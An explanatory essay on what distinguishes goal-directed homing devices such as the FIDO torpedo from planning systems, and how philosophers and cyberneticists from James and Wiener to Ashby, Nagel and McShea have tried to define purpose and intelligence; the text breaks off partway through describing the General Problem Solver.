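# What separates problem-solving systems from homing devices, and when a system should be called intelligent

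## Two ways of reaching a target

A goal-directed system's behaviour tends toward some end state and adjusts when something disturbs it. This describes a thermostat, a torpedo that steers toward engine noise, a chess program, a traveller planning a journey, and perhaps a mosquito flying to a person's arm. Most people would call the traveller intelligent but not the thermostat, and psychologists, philosophers and engineers have argued for more than a century about what makes the difference. Some hold that it is only a matter of degree. Others draw a line where a system begins to compare possible actions before acting, or where it acts on something it represents. Still others think the distinction depends on how an observer chooses to describe the system.

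A homing device reaches a target by repeatedly using one fixed rule to reduce one sensed error. A planner, as the term is used here, is a program that has a map and picks a route by working out beforehand where each possible route leads. In open space the two may behave almost identically, so it takes an obstacle to reveal the difference.

### How a homing torpedo steers

The US Navy's Mark 24 torpedo, nicknamed FIDO, is a useful example of a homing device because it worked and its steering was simple enough to describe in a paragraph. Aircraft dropped it near submerged submarines. The Navy asked for such a weapon in late 1941. According to the Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, an instalment of Frederick Milford's history of American torpedoes, FIDO sank its first U-boat in May 1943 and accounted for 37 submarines in all.

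Four hydrophones (underwater microphones) sat around the torpedo's middle, at the left, right, top and bottom. The body blocked sound, so noise from a submarine to the left reached the left hydrophone more strongly than the right one. A circuit amplified the two signals, turned each into a steady voltage and subtracted one from the other. The sign of the resulting voltage indicated which side the noise was on, and its size indicated how uneven the noise was between the two sides. This voltage started the rudder motor, which ran until a second voltage, which tracked the rudder's position, cancelled the first. The rudder therefore came to rest at an angle proportional to the difference between the two sides. As the nose swung toward the noise, the difference shrank and the rudder moved back toward the centre. A nearly identical circuit controlled up-and-down steering.

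In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the goal state drives a correction that shrinks the gap. The classic statement of this idea is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The paper counts a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful and describes its kind of control as depending on "the margin of error at which the object stands" relative to its goal.

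Suppose a homing device's target lies 40 degrees off its nose, and each correction removes half of the error. The error runs 40, 20, 10, 5 degrees, and so on toward zero. If a current swings the nose 30 degrees the wrong way when the error has fallen to 10, the next reading is 40 and the sequence starts again. The device doesn't need to record the current or calculate where it has been, because each correction depends only on the latest reading.

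If each correction removes a fraction *g* of the error *e*, the next error is (1 − *g*)*e*, so the error shrinks toward zero only when *g* is between 0 and 2.

| Fraction of the error removed each time | Successive errors, in degrees |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40, 20, 10, 5 |
| 1 | 40, 0 |
| 1.5 | 40, −20, 10, −5 |
| 2 | 40, −40, 40, −40 |
| 2.5 | 40, −60, 90, −135 |

A minus sign means the nose has swung past the target. In the bottom row each swing overshoots by more than the last, and the device never settles. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this failure in a machine that follows a moving light, and compared it with the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient can sit still, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills.

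The arithmetic simplifies the real weapon. FIDO corrected continuously instead of in steps, its rudder set a rate of turn rather than a finished turn, and its target moved. The loop found the submarine, but FIDO also had a depth gauge and a pendulum that held it at a fixed depth until the noise was strong enough. They took over again if FIDO rose above about 40 feet, which kept it away from ships on the surface.

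The loop tracks noise, which need not come from the target. Another Naval Submarine League article recounts how an early prototype fired by Harvard engineers turned at once toward a distant fishing boat and was lost. The Allies exploited the same weakness in the German T-5, an acoustic torpedo that U-boats used against convoy escorts. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American analysis written soon after the war, describes how an escort towed a set of metal pipes about 200 yards behind it, which banged together and made far more noise than the ship. In October 1944 the US Navy ran captured T-5s against this gear 20 times and found that it gave good protection. When the ship made 15 knots or more, the torpedo could not overtake the pipes and weaved back and forth behind them. It is harder to know how well the pipes worked in combat, because most of the torpedoes that missed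 left no trace in Allied records. Seven of the 32 escorts that T-5s probably hit were towing noisemakers at the time.

### A wall in the way

Now suppose there is a wall between the device and its target that sound can pass through. The device has reached the wall and is facing it head-on. The target is 3 metres straight ahead, on the far side. The wall ends 4 metres to the device's right and 10 metres to its left.

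The homing device stays with its nose against the wall and its propeller turning. Its control loop is still working. The left and right hydrophones receive equally strong signals, so the error is zero and the rudder is centred, which is the condition the mechanism is designed to produce. The error signal doesn't measure whether the device is moving.

A planner with a map of the same scene can compare three courses. Going straight ahead never reaches the target. Going left takes 10 metres along the wall and then about 10.4 more to the target. Going right takes 4 metres along the wall and then 5 more (the sides of a 3-4-5 triangle), a total of 9 metres. So the planner goes right, even though this takes it further from the target for the first 4 metres, from 3 metres away to 5. The angle between its heading and the target also grows, to 90 degrees as soon as it turns along the wall and to 143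 degrees by the corner. The homing rule would turn the device back toward the target at the first opportunity, putting it against the wall again.

Changing the size of the correction does not help here. A rule that accepts only steps that reduce the distance to the target excludes the first step of every successful route, and so does a rule that always turns toward the target. To go round the obstacle, a system needs a reason to accept a worse position now, and the planner has one because it predicts where the route will end. The biologist Michael Levin uses nearly the same scene in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), where a dog at a fence must move away from its goal to reach it. He proposes estimating a system's degree of intelligence by how well it avoids getting stuck at such points.

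### Filings, Romeo and a frog

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James used obstacles to distinguish intelligent behaviour from mechanical behaviour. Iron filings sprinkled near a magnet fly to it and stick, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card for ever and never move around its edge. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if someone builds a wall, he climbs it or finds another way. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it ends at the magnet "depends on accidents", whereas Romeo's end is fixed and his path can change without limit. James took the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, as the mark of mind, and he thought people already used this test to tell an intelligent performance from a mechanical one.

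FIDO falls between James's two examples. Filings don't correct errors. If the magnet moves, it pulls them somewhere else, but they have no sensor, no means of comparison and no rudder. The torpedo does have a fixed end and, in open water, a varying path. It can start from any heading, and when the submarine turns, it turns too. But it can't find a way round a wall, just as the filings can't find a way round the card. James's contrast combines two abilities, correcting an error and finding a way round an obstacle, and half a century later engineers built machines that had only the first.

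In James's other pair of examples, air bubbles that rise under an upturned jar of water stay trapped, while a frog in the same position pokes about until it happens on the rim, dives under it and comes up for air. The frog gets out, but it need not have worked out the route in advance. James also reports that the physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed the cerebral hemispheres of frogs and found that they would often still go down and escape under the rim. Goltz concluded that the hemispheres are not the only seat of intellect in a frog. James cites this argument to show which test physiologists were using, and does not judge whether the conclusion follows.

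A detour doesn't by itself show how the system came to make it. The system may have used trial and error or planning, or, more simply, its designers may have foreseen the situation and built in the response, as they did with the T-5. When the crew expected the torpedo to miss on the first pass, they could set it to circle after it lost the difference between its two channels, until it picked up the ship again. Part of that circle took it away from the ship. Someone could do the same for the wall by adding a touch sensor and a rule to turn right when blocked and follow the wall until the way to the noise is clear. This improved torpedo would cover the same 9 metres as the planner, and a spectator who saw only that one run could not tell them apart. If someone then closed off the right-hand end of the wall and marked the change on the map, the planner would set off to the left, but the torpedo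 would still turn right.

### What a large repertoire might mean

A system's repertoire is the range of responses available to it. The size of the repertoire does not clearly separate the planner from the torpedo, because "large" can mean at least four things here, and the torpedo's repertoire is quite large in some of those senses.

It might mean **many distinct outputs**, but this reading is wrong because it ranks the torpedo above a chess program. A rudder that can stop at any angle has infinitely many positions, whereas a chess program has exactly 20 legal moves at the start of a game. The extra angles also add little. Harvard's engineers analysed and tested a version of the steering in which the rudder could only go hard left or hard right, and they found, in the Naval Submarine League's account, that it "would perform equally well". The worked example shows why this is plausible. If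 the device turns 15 degrees toward the louder side every time, whatever the size of the error, an initial error of 40 degrees becomes 25, 10, −5, 10, −5, and the device weaves its way to the target using two commands. Counting only outputs that differ in kind would require a definition of "different in kind", which would probably depend on what the outputs are for or where they lead, so it would no longer be a count of outputs.

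A second reading is **plasticity**, the ability to reach the same end by different routes from different starting points. This is close to what James had in mind. Gary Cziko's chapter *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* describes an experiment by D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman. Macfarlane's rats learned to swim through a maze to reach food. He then put in a raised floor, so that they had to wade. Wading takes quite different movements, so if the rats had learned a chain of swimming strokes, they should have had to relearn the maze. After a single run they did as well as before, so what they had learned was not a fixed sequence of movements.

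Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, build a general account of intelligence on this idea and apply it to cells and tissues as well as animals. They open with a definition they credit to James, "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", though the phrase in James's opening chapter is "the fixed end, the varying means". Plasticity separates Romeo clearly from the filings but less clearly from FIDO, which reached submarines along a different curve on every run. FIDO had no routes that began by heading away from the target, so anyone who relies on plasticity has to specify how varied the routes must be.

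A problem-solving system can also be given **many different goals**. FIDO had only one, the noise of a submerged submarine. When the Navy wanted a version that submarines could fire at escort ships, engineers added launching gear and replaced the switch that kept the torpedo below a set depth with one that kept it above a set depth. This version entered service as a separate weapon, the Mark 27. A route planner can accept a new destination without being rebuilt. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes transient goals, such as a car's destination, which the system drops once it has reached them, from invariant goals, such as staying within safety limits, which it must maintain throughout. A self-driving car has both. But counting goals can be misleading in the same way as counting rudder angles. A thermostat can be set to any temperature between 5 and 30 degrees, but this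 is not very impressive because it uses the same rule for every setting.

The remaining possibility is that the system **works out its responses when needed** instead of storing them. FIDO's designers decided before launch how the rudder would respond to every difference in sound, and they stored those responses in a circuit, much as they could have stored them in a written list. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) summarises a well-known textbook classification by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Its lowest level consists of simple reflex agents, which apply fixed condition-action rules to whatever they sense at the moment; the standard example is a thermostat. The next level adds a simple internal model to the rules. The planner at the wall, by contrast, used one of several planning methods to compare routes and produce the instruction "turn right here", so nobody had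 to write it down beforehand.

Abram Demski draws a similar contrast in *Selection vs Control*, an essay on what people mean by optimisation. A heat-seeking missile travels only one path and has to rely on the feedback it gets along the way. A chess program also plays only one game, but before each move it examines many moves that it will never make. Demski treats the boundary as blurry. A guided missile might contain a simple model of where its target is and still steer by formula, without any search (he says he is unsure about actual missiles), and he suspects that systems become "agent-like" at some point before they use explicit search.

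A system can fit one of these readings and not another. The torpedo with the wall-following rule has more routes than FIDO, but all of its responses are stored. A program that plans afresh each time but can only plan routes to the same front door works out its responses but has a single goal. Someone who says that intelligence requires a large repertoire could therefore mean several incompatible things, and would classify these machines differently depending on which they meant. Setting aside the number of outputs, the main views disagree about whether intelligence lies in the variety of routes, the variety of goals, working out the response at the time, or none of these.

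## The view that the difference is one of degree

If the torpedo and the traveller differ only in degree, the traveller must have more of something they share. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this might be prediction. Others have counted a system's responses, or the starting points and disturbances from which it can still reach its goal.

The 1943 paper grew out of a wartime project. Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The historian of science Andrew Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed, but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

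### From a thrown stone to a stone-thrower

The three authors classified an object's behaviour by its output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and by how that output depends on its input (any outside event that changes the object). They ignored its materials and inner workings. They divided behaviour into two classes, then divided one of those, and continued this way until they reached predictive behaviour.

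| The behaviour is | if | Cases that fail | Cases that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | the object itself supplies the energy | a thrown stone, a soaring bird | a torpedo under power |
| purposeful | an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition | a roulette wheel, a clock | a target-seeking torpedo |
| controlled by feedback | signals from the goal alter it along the way | a snake striking at a frog | a torpedo, an amoeba |
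| predictive | it aims at where the goal will be | an amoeba, a bloodhound on a trail | a cat chasing a mouse |
| predictive to a higher order | it allows for more than one moving path | a cat chasing a mouse | a person throwing a stone at a moving target |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behavior purposeful when it is directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A clock is built for a purpose, but its hands are not moving toward any final position. A gun can be fired at a target or at random, and its mechanism works the same way in both cases. In a target-seeking torpedo, the seeking is part of how the machine runs, so the paper calls it intrinsically purposeful.

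Their treatment of feedback is less consistent. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve signals from its eyes probably could not reach its muscles in time to change the movement, so they classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Yet they had just written that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are consistent only if the snake's look at the frog before the strike meets that requirement, and they do ask for signals from the goal only "at some time". But they also put in this class a machine that someone has set to hit a light it cannot detect. In that case, only the person who aimed the machine received signals from the goal. It is hard to see why this machine is purposeful if an aimed gun is not.

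The division between predictive and non-predictive behaviour matters most for intelligence. An amoeba follows the source of whatever attracts it, while a cat runs toward the place where the mouse will be. Suppose a mouse starts 8 metres from a cat and runs at 3 metres a second, at right angles to the line between them, and the cat runs at 5 metres a second. If the cat always ran toward the mouse's present position, it would follow a curve 12.5 metres long and catch the mouse after 2.5 seconds. If it aimed for the point where their paths will meet, it would run 10 metres in a straight line and catch the mouse after 2 seconds. Prediction saves half a second, which might decide the chase if the mouse were faster or had a hole nearby.

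The cat makes a first-order prediction because it foresees one path, the mouse's. Someone who throws a stone at a running animal makes a second-order prediction because they have to foresee both the animal's path and the stone's. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires a higher-order prediction, though the paper does not list the extra paths. An animal's senses limit what it can predict. A bloodhound on a trail can tell from the strength of the scent roughly how far away the source is, but that is too little information to extrapolate a path. Sight gives positions in several dimensions. The nervous system also limits prediction. The authors thought it likely that a rat or a dog could not manage a third- or fourth-order prediction, and suggested that part of the gap between humans and other mammals might lie in the order of prediction each can reach. They reported no experiment to test this.

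Order of prediction does not match what most people mean by intelligence, though it is an attractive measure because it would turn a vague difference between dogs and people into a number. An anti-aircraft predictor has to allow for the path of the aircraft and the flight of the shell, so it ranks with the stone-thrower and above the cat. The planner at the wall is hard to place. Its target stands still, so it has only its own path to foresee, but it foresees three versions of that path and chooses among them, and the classification does not account for choosing. A machine could predict to the tenth order and still have only one way to act on the result.

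The authors wrote that each split in their classification picks out one feature arbitrarily and leaves "an amorphous remainder", and that other classifications were available, for example by the number of ways in which an object can move. They preferred theirs partly because it singled out prediction and partly because it applied equally to machines and living things. They agreed that machines and living things are very different inside, but they knew of no difference in kind between the broad classes of behaviour that each can show.

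### A target that isn't there

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost every step of the 1943 paper's argument. The paper defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that on this definition a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also complained that the paper never explains the "correlation" with another object that is supposed to mark the final condition. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, a requirement so weak that a stone meets it by rolling downhill and stopping against a tree. He also thought it was difficult to say which of a machine's many end states is its goal without implicitly relying on the purposes of the people who use it.

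Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Richard Taylor's criticism in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, published in the same journal that October. They remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything in their original paper, and reproached him for offering no account of purpose himself. In their view, purpose comes in degrees, and the degree an observer sees depends partly on what the observer wants to find out. They defended using the same terms for people and machines by arguing that the methods that work for studying machines are also the only fruitful ones for studying human behaviour.

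Taylor accepted the reproach but denied that it weakened his criticisms. On the account he then gave, behaviour is purposeful when the agent wants something and believes the behaviour will help bring it about. He noted that people need not watch their own behaviour to discover what they are trying to do. This is awkward for a definition that relies on an outside observer, and the 1943 paper had partly conceded the point by tracing the whole concept of purpose to our awareness of voluntary action. In the paper's example, a person who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to his mouth but does not separately choose each muscle movement.

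The longest-lasting objection concerns targets that do not exist. A man can grope in the dark for matches that are not there, and his groping is as purposeful as if they were. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, credit this "missing goal-object" problem to the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who wrote in 1959 about people seeking the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. No signal from the Grail can correct the seeker's course, so feedback from the goal cannot be what makes the search purposeful. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up.

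A defender of feedback can reply that the goal need not be an object. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 25 degrees in a house whose boiler can manage only 19. No room is at 25 degrees to send a signal, but the thermostat can still act on the difference between its reading and its setting. This reply relies on something inside the thermostat that stands in for the goal, which is a large concession for a theory that set out to ignore what is inside the system.

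The reply also doesn't cover FIDO, which had no stored description of a submarine. When it ran at its preset depth in a silent sea, it could be said to be looking for a submarine only because of what it would have done if it had heard one. Okasha accepts that such hypothetical behaviour may help, but he thinks it is better to stop relying on behaviour and look for the goal inside the system.

### Serving a purpose and having one

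In a critique included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the cyberneticists had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who built and launched it, but has none of its own. Connecting a sensor to a rudder gives a machine a sort of perception and movement, but an animal also has needs. A hungry animal has something at stake in catching its prey. A machine that stops running still exists and someone can restart it later, but an organism has to keep working to exist.

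The torpedoes provide some evidence against the claim that their makers' purposes account for everything. The Harvard engineers did not want their prototype to chase a fishing boat, and the German navy did not want the T-5 to weave about behind a set of banging pipes. An observer could have predicted those runs from the control loop but not from the makers' intentions. So in one sense the torpedo is directed at something regardless of what anyone wants from it. Jonas could accept all this and say that the mechanism was failing at someone else's purpose, and that the failure did not matter to the torpedo.

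Some philosophers of biology agree with his point about need. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama ground an organism's norms in its self-maintenance and treat its particular goals as many layers of means for keeping its organisation going. On this account, a bacterium has goals of its own, but a torpedo that does nothing to maintain itself does not.

Jonas may be right about purpose, but his view makes a poor test of intelligence. Unlike a bacterium, a chess program has no needs. If he is right, the program serves someone else's goal, but it still works out its moves. The planner at the wall likewise finds the 9-metre route whether or not arriving matters to it.

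### Twelve disturbances and three responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) treated goals as set outside his theory, for example that a cat must keep dry or a fish must keep wet. He asked what a system needs, and how much of it, to reach a given goal despite disturbances. Part of his answer concerns how many different responses the system can make.

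He set up the problem as a game. A disturbance occurs, a regulator that knows the disturbance picks a response, and a table gives the outcome of each combination. Suppose a room should be as close to 20 degrees as possible without going above it. Each night the cold lowers the temperature by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 11, so there are twelve possible disturbances. The heater can stay off, add 4 degrees or add 8, and its controller gets an exact forecast before picking a setting. The table shows the resulting temperatures, with the best choice for each night in bold.

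| Degrees lost | Heater off | Heater adds 4 | Heater adds 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **20** | 24 | 28 |
| 1 | **19** | 23 | 27 |
| 2 | **18** | 22 | 26 |
| 3 | **17** | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 | **20** | 24 |
| 5 | 15 | **19** | 23 |
| 6 | 14 | **18** | 22 |
| 7 | 13 | **17** | 21 |
| 8 | 12 | 16 | **20** |
| 9 | 11 | 15 | **19** |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | **18** |
| 11 | 9 | 13 | **17** |

The bold cells contain four different temperatures, which is the fewest possible. The controller must pick one cell from each of twelve rows. No temperature appears twice in any of the three columns, so each can cover at most three rows, and covering all twelve takes at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 temperatures. To hold the room at exactly 20 every night, the heater would need twelve settings.

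With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, at least *r*/*c* outcomes remain. Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. The variety of the outcomes is then at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. In base 2 the example gives 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. It is a fact about rectangular tables, so no invention can overcome it. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot.

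This form of the law assumes that no outcome repeats within a column, so if the regulator never changed its response, every disturbance would lead to a different result. Often the surroundings absorb some of the variety without the regulator's help. If good insulation made the losses come in pairs, so that each temperature appeared twice in a column, the minimum would fall from four outcomes to two. Ashby extended the theorem to cover such repeats, but people often leave them out and say that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn point out in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, that this stronger claim is false in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements. With these two actions, it usually ends up somewhere suitable, even though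 it lives among many kinds of food and poison.

The law explains why a torpedo that always turns right when blocked can't reliably get past a wall whose right-hand end is closed on some days and whose left-hand end is closed on others. There are two disturbances and only one response, so there must be two outcomes. The torpedo gets through on some days and stays stuck on the others, and better sensors or a faster motor would make no difference. A system that can turn either way might get through every time. In this sense, any system, whether a thermostat or a traveller, needs a larger repertoire to do well in a more varied world.

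But having enough responses doesn't guarantee that a system will use them well. A heater with twelve settings selected at random would do worse than the one in the table. The law also applies only to the number of outcomes, not to how good they are. If the heater's settings added 0, 1 and 2 degrees instead, a controller could still reduce the outcomes to four, but they would be 20, 17, 14 and 11 degrees, and the room would be at 11 on three of the twelve nights.

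The law also does not distinguish stored responses from ones that a system works out. The bold cells give a short list of settings: off for losses up to 3 degrees, the lower setting for 4 to 7, and the higher for 8 to 11. A controller could read this list off a card or calculate the best setting each evening, and the minimum would be four either way. Similarly, a torpedo that stored responses for both layouts of the wall, and could detect which one it faced, would satisfy the law as well as a planner would. Ashby later published a separate theorem with Roger Conant on whether a good regulator must also contain a model of what it regulates.

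A response can also be defined in different ways. Ashby let a whole pattern of actions count as one response, such as everything a railway signalman does to bring several trains through his section. By that definition, a complete route round a wall is one response, and so is the entire curve that FIDO followed to a submarine. Counting rudder angles instead would give a different number of responses. The law holds for any consistent way of counting, but it doesn't determine which way measures intelligence.

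Ashby came closer to the difference between homing and planning when he considered regulators that have no forecast of the disturbance. An ordinary thermostat cannot detect that someone is about to open a window, so it responds only after the temperature has begun to fall. In the one-move game of the table, a regulator that had to wait for the outcome before responding could achieve nothing. Real thermostats work because rooms cool gradually, so a small error provides enough information to prevent a large one. But such a regulator can never be perfect, because the better it holds the temperature steady, the less information it receives about the disturbance.

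A mouse that bolts for its hole when it sees a cat responds to the threat and avoids the harm altogether. Ashby treated the threat and the harm as two routes by which information can reach a regulator, and he regarded faster nerves and a sense of smell as ways of getting it there sooner. This fits the view that the difference is one of degree, since a warning can come earlier or later by any amount. But it does not cover the planner's use of its map to compare the results of responses it never made.

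### A marble in a bowl

Philosophers developed a related idea by asking how much conditions can vary while a system still reaches its goal. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) described cases in which an earlier event affects both what a system does and the circumstances it will meet, and the two fit together to produce the goal. When a submarine turned left, the turn changed where FIDO needed to go and, through the noise, where FIDO was heading. If the submarine had turned right, both would have been different but would still have matched. Ashby thought this scheme was equivalent to his own table, if he had read Sommerhoff correctly. In 1953 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed that the mark of goal-directed behaviour is plasticity, meaning that the behaviour heads for the goal under a variety of circumstances.

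In the 1970s Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, combined plasticity with persistence, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance. One of his examples was human blood, which stays about 90 per cent water because the body compensates when a person drinks too much or too little. His account doesn't mention wanting or intending, which Nagel saw as an advantage because he wanted one account to cover people, tadpoles and machines.

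A marble in a bowl seems to meet both requirements. It ends up at the bottom from any point on the rim where someone releases it, which is plasticity. If someone flicks it while it is settling, it rolls back, which is persistence. Yet hardly anyone would say the marble is pursuing the bottom, and if it counts as goal-directed, so does almost anything that settles.

The 1943 classification would have excluded the marble at the first division, because all the marble's energy comes from whoever lifted or flicked it. But that division also excludes a soaring bird, which draws its energy from moving air and may be steering toward a particular tree.

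Nagel had a different reply, which Okasha reports under the name "orthogonality". The variables that control a goal-directed process must be independent, meaning that the value of one must not fix the value of the other by physical law alone. The marble does not meet this condition, because for a given marble in a given bowl, the distance from the bottom fixes the force pulling the marble back, and nobody can change one while holding the other constant. In FIDO, the difference in sound between the two sides and the angle of the rudder normally match only because a circuit makes them match. An engineer could clamp the rudder hard left while the noise came from the right. The regulation of blood also meets the condition, since the kidneys can fail to respond when the blood becomes too dilute.

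This captures part of the difference, but it depends on which variables one compares. The marble's position and the slope of the bowl beneath it look independent too, provided that altering the bowl is allowed. A potter could have made the bowl flat there or tilted it the other way, just as an engineer could have wired FIDO's rudder differently. Nagel's defender can answer that the bowl does nothing when someone flicks the marble, whereas the rudder moves when the submarine does. This answer draws on the other part of Nagel's account. As Lee and McShea describe it, a goal-directed system has several parts, and when one changes, others compensate. This is a better answer, but it depends on the mechanism, so two systems could follow identical paths to identical places and only one of them would be goal-directed.

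Okasha calls the independence requirement "somewhat obscure" and concludes that accounts of this type have failed. In his view, no single version excludes the marble, handles goals that a system never reaches, and also identifies which end state is the goal. He is perhaps too pessimistic about identifying the goal. He recounts the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Wright held that the plankton's goal is constant light, even if they benefit from something that accompanies light, and that experimenters can show this by moving an artificial lamp. The Allies' noisemakers were in effect the same experiment. A T-5 that turned away from the ship and followed the pipes was directed at noise. Such tests narrow down the candidates, but they can't distinguish noise from, say, an equal signal in both hydrophones, because the torpedo never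 gets one without the other.

Okasha also doubts that these processes share a single property that could come in degrees. Knowing how a salmon finds its stream does not help a biologist explain how a salamander regrows a leg. Such processes may be alike mainly in how people react to them. This suspicion leads toward the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent.

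### Measuring persistence and plasticity

The biologist Daniel McShea has revived Nagel's two features, persistence and plasticity, but unlike Nagel he does not try to define goal-directedness. Lee and McShea proposed a way to measure each feature. Persistence is how much more likely than chance a system is to move toward its goal after something has knocked it off course. In their example, a passing pod of whales diverts a homing torpedo, which turns back toward its target ship when the whales have gone. Plasticity is how much longer a system's path becomes as its starting point gets further from the goal, compared with a system that goes straight there. If starting 10 metres further away adds 12 metres to the path, the system is close to perfect, and if it adds 100 metres, the system is mostly wandering.

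Lee and McShea applied these measures to *E. coli* bacteria moving up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. They scored both on the same two scales, persistence and plasticity, and found the scores partly independent. They take this as evidence that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two components, so it could be composite, as intelligence could be. They set no minimum score for goal-directedness, and they say the scores alone are not enough to decide whether to call a system goal-directed.

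The measures therefore don't solve the problem of the marble, which would score very well on them. If the bowl were filled with syrup so that the marble couldn't overshoot, it would move straight to the bottom from wherever someone put it. A bacterium takes a much more crooked path to its food because it keeps changing direction at random.

McShea's broader theory explains goal-directedness partly by something outside the system. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), McShea argued that organisms, thermostats and torpedoes all consist of something that moves within a larger structure, which guides it. For a bacterium this structure is the chemical gradient, and for FIDO it would be the sound spreading out from the submarine. He and others now call the structure a field, and *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) states that on this theory goal-directedness requires no intentionality. In *Freedom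 and purpose in biology* (2016), McShea argued that persistent and plastic behaviour arises when a system is partly free to wander and partly directed by the field. The marble in syrup has almost no freedom to wander, so it might belong at the very bottom of the scale or off it. But an *Aeon* essay by proponents of the theory, which the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes, claims that the theory "even explains falling rocks", and if falling rocks belong on the scale, the marble does too.

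That would not trouble someone who wants a continuous scale of goal-directedness. A worse problem with using it as a scale of intelligence is that it counts detours as faults. The planner at the wall moved away from the target for 4 of its 9 metres, and its route was three times as long as the straight line. Lee and McShea designed their measures for open space and note that some boundaries call for a correction. A fair correction would compare the planner's path with the shortest one round the wall, but the scorer would have to solve the same problem as the planner to find that path.

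## The view that intelligence begins with problem solving

The planner at the wall compares courses of action before taking any of them, and the torpedo doesn't. This is the main difference between them, and measures of persistence and plasticity leave it out. On a view with a long history in philosophy and a central place in early artificial intelligence, intelligence begins with this comparison. A program that can only solve puzzles therefore counts as intelligent, while a homing device doesn't, however accurate it is. The Cambridge University Press book *Problem Solving* calls problem solving one of the most fundamental cognitive abilities, if not the most fundamental, and its examples range from planning the way home to proving theorems.

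### Descartes on clocks and reason

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes argued that no machine could pass for a person. He gave two tests for telling real people from machines that looked like us and copied our actions as closely as possible. The first test was conversation. He could easily conceive of a machine that asked what we wanted when touched in one place and cried out in pain when touched in another, but not of one that could arrange words to suit whatever anyone said to it, as chatbots now do. The second test was action in general. A machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

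Descartes based the second test on the claim that reason is a "universal instrument", useful on every occasion, whereas a machine's parts "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". Life presents so many different occasions that he thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to have an arrangement for each, which at the time meant impossible in practice, not self-contradictory. The torpedo with the wall-following rule fits his description quite well, because the extra rule gets it round a wall but will not help it out of a net.

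Descartes applied the same reasoning to animals. Some animals do certain things better than we do but show no skill at all in others. He argued that if their successes came from reason, they would have more of it than we have and would surpass us in everything. He compared them to a clock, which measures time more exactly than any person, and concluded that they have no reason at all. This conclusion goes too far, because people's abilities are uneven too, and an animal might reason about a few matters and not others. But his test is still a good one, because it depends on what a system does in an unfamiliar situation rather than how well it does its usual job.

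The weak step is the claim that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action. Descartes had partly undermined this claim a few lines earlier. He wrote that the body alone, working as a machine, has a "fantasy" that can alter the ideas it receives from the senses and make new ones from them. It can also move the limbs in as many ways as our own limbs move without the will. A machine that can recombine what it already has does not need a separate arrangement for each action.

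### The General Problem Solver

Three centuries later, programmers built machines that worked by recombination. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence research, looked back on the field's first twenty years and wrote that people generally take the ability to solve problems as "a prime indicator" of intelligence (Newell and Simon, 1976). They defined a problem in terms of a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Someone has a problem when they have the test but their generator does not immediately produce anything that passes it. In chess, for example, anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but no known procedure directly produces winning moves.

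Newell and Simon used this definition to answer a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something they don't know, since they would not recognise it if they found it. Plato answered that we remember it from a previous existence. Newell and Simon argued that no previous existence is needed, because a person can know how to check an answer without knowing how to produce it.

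Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw developed the General Problem Solver in about 1957. They wanted to separate general methods of solving problems from the details of particular tasks, and they took many of those methods from records of people thinking aloud as they worked. The user describes the starting situation, the goal and the operators, which are actions that turn one situation into another. The user also tells the program which operators reduce which differences, and which differences are the hardest to remove. The program then works as follows:

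1. It compares the present situation with the goal, and stops if they match.
2. If they don't match, it picks out the hardest difference between them.
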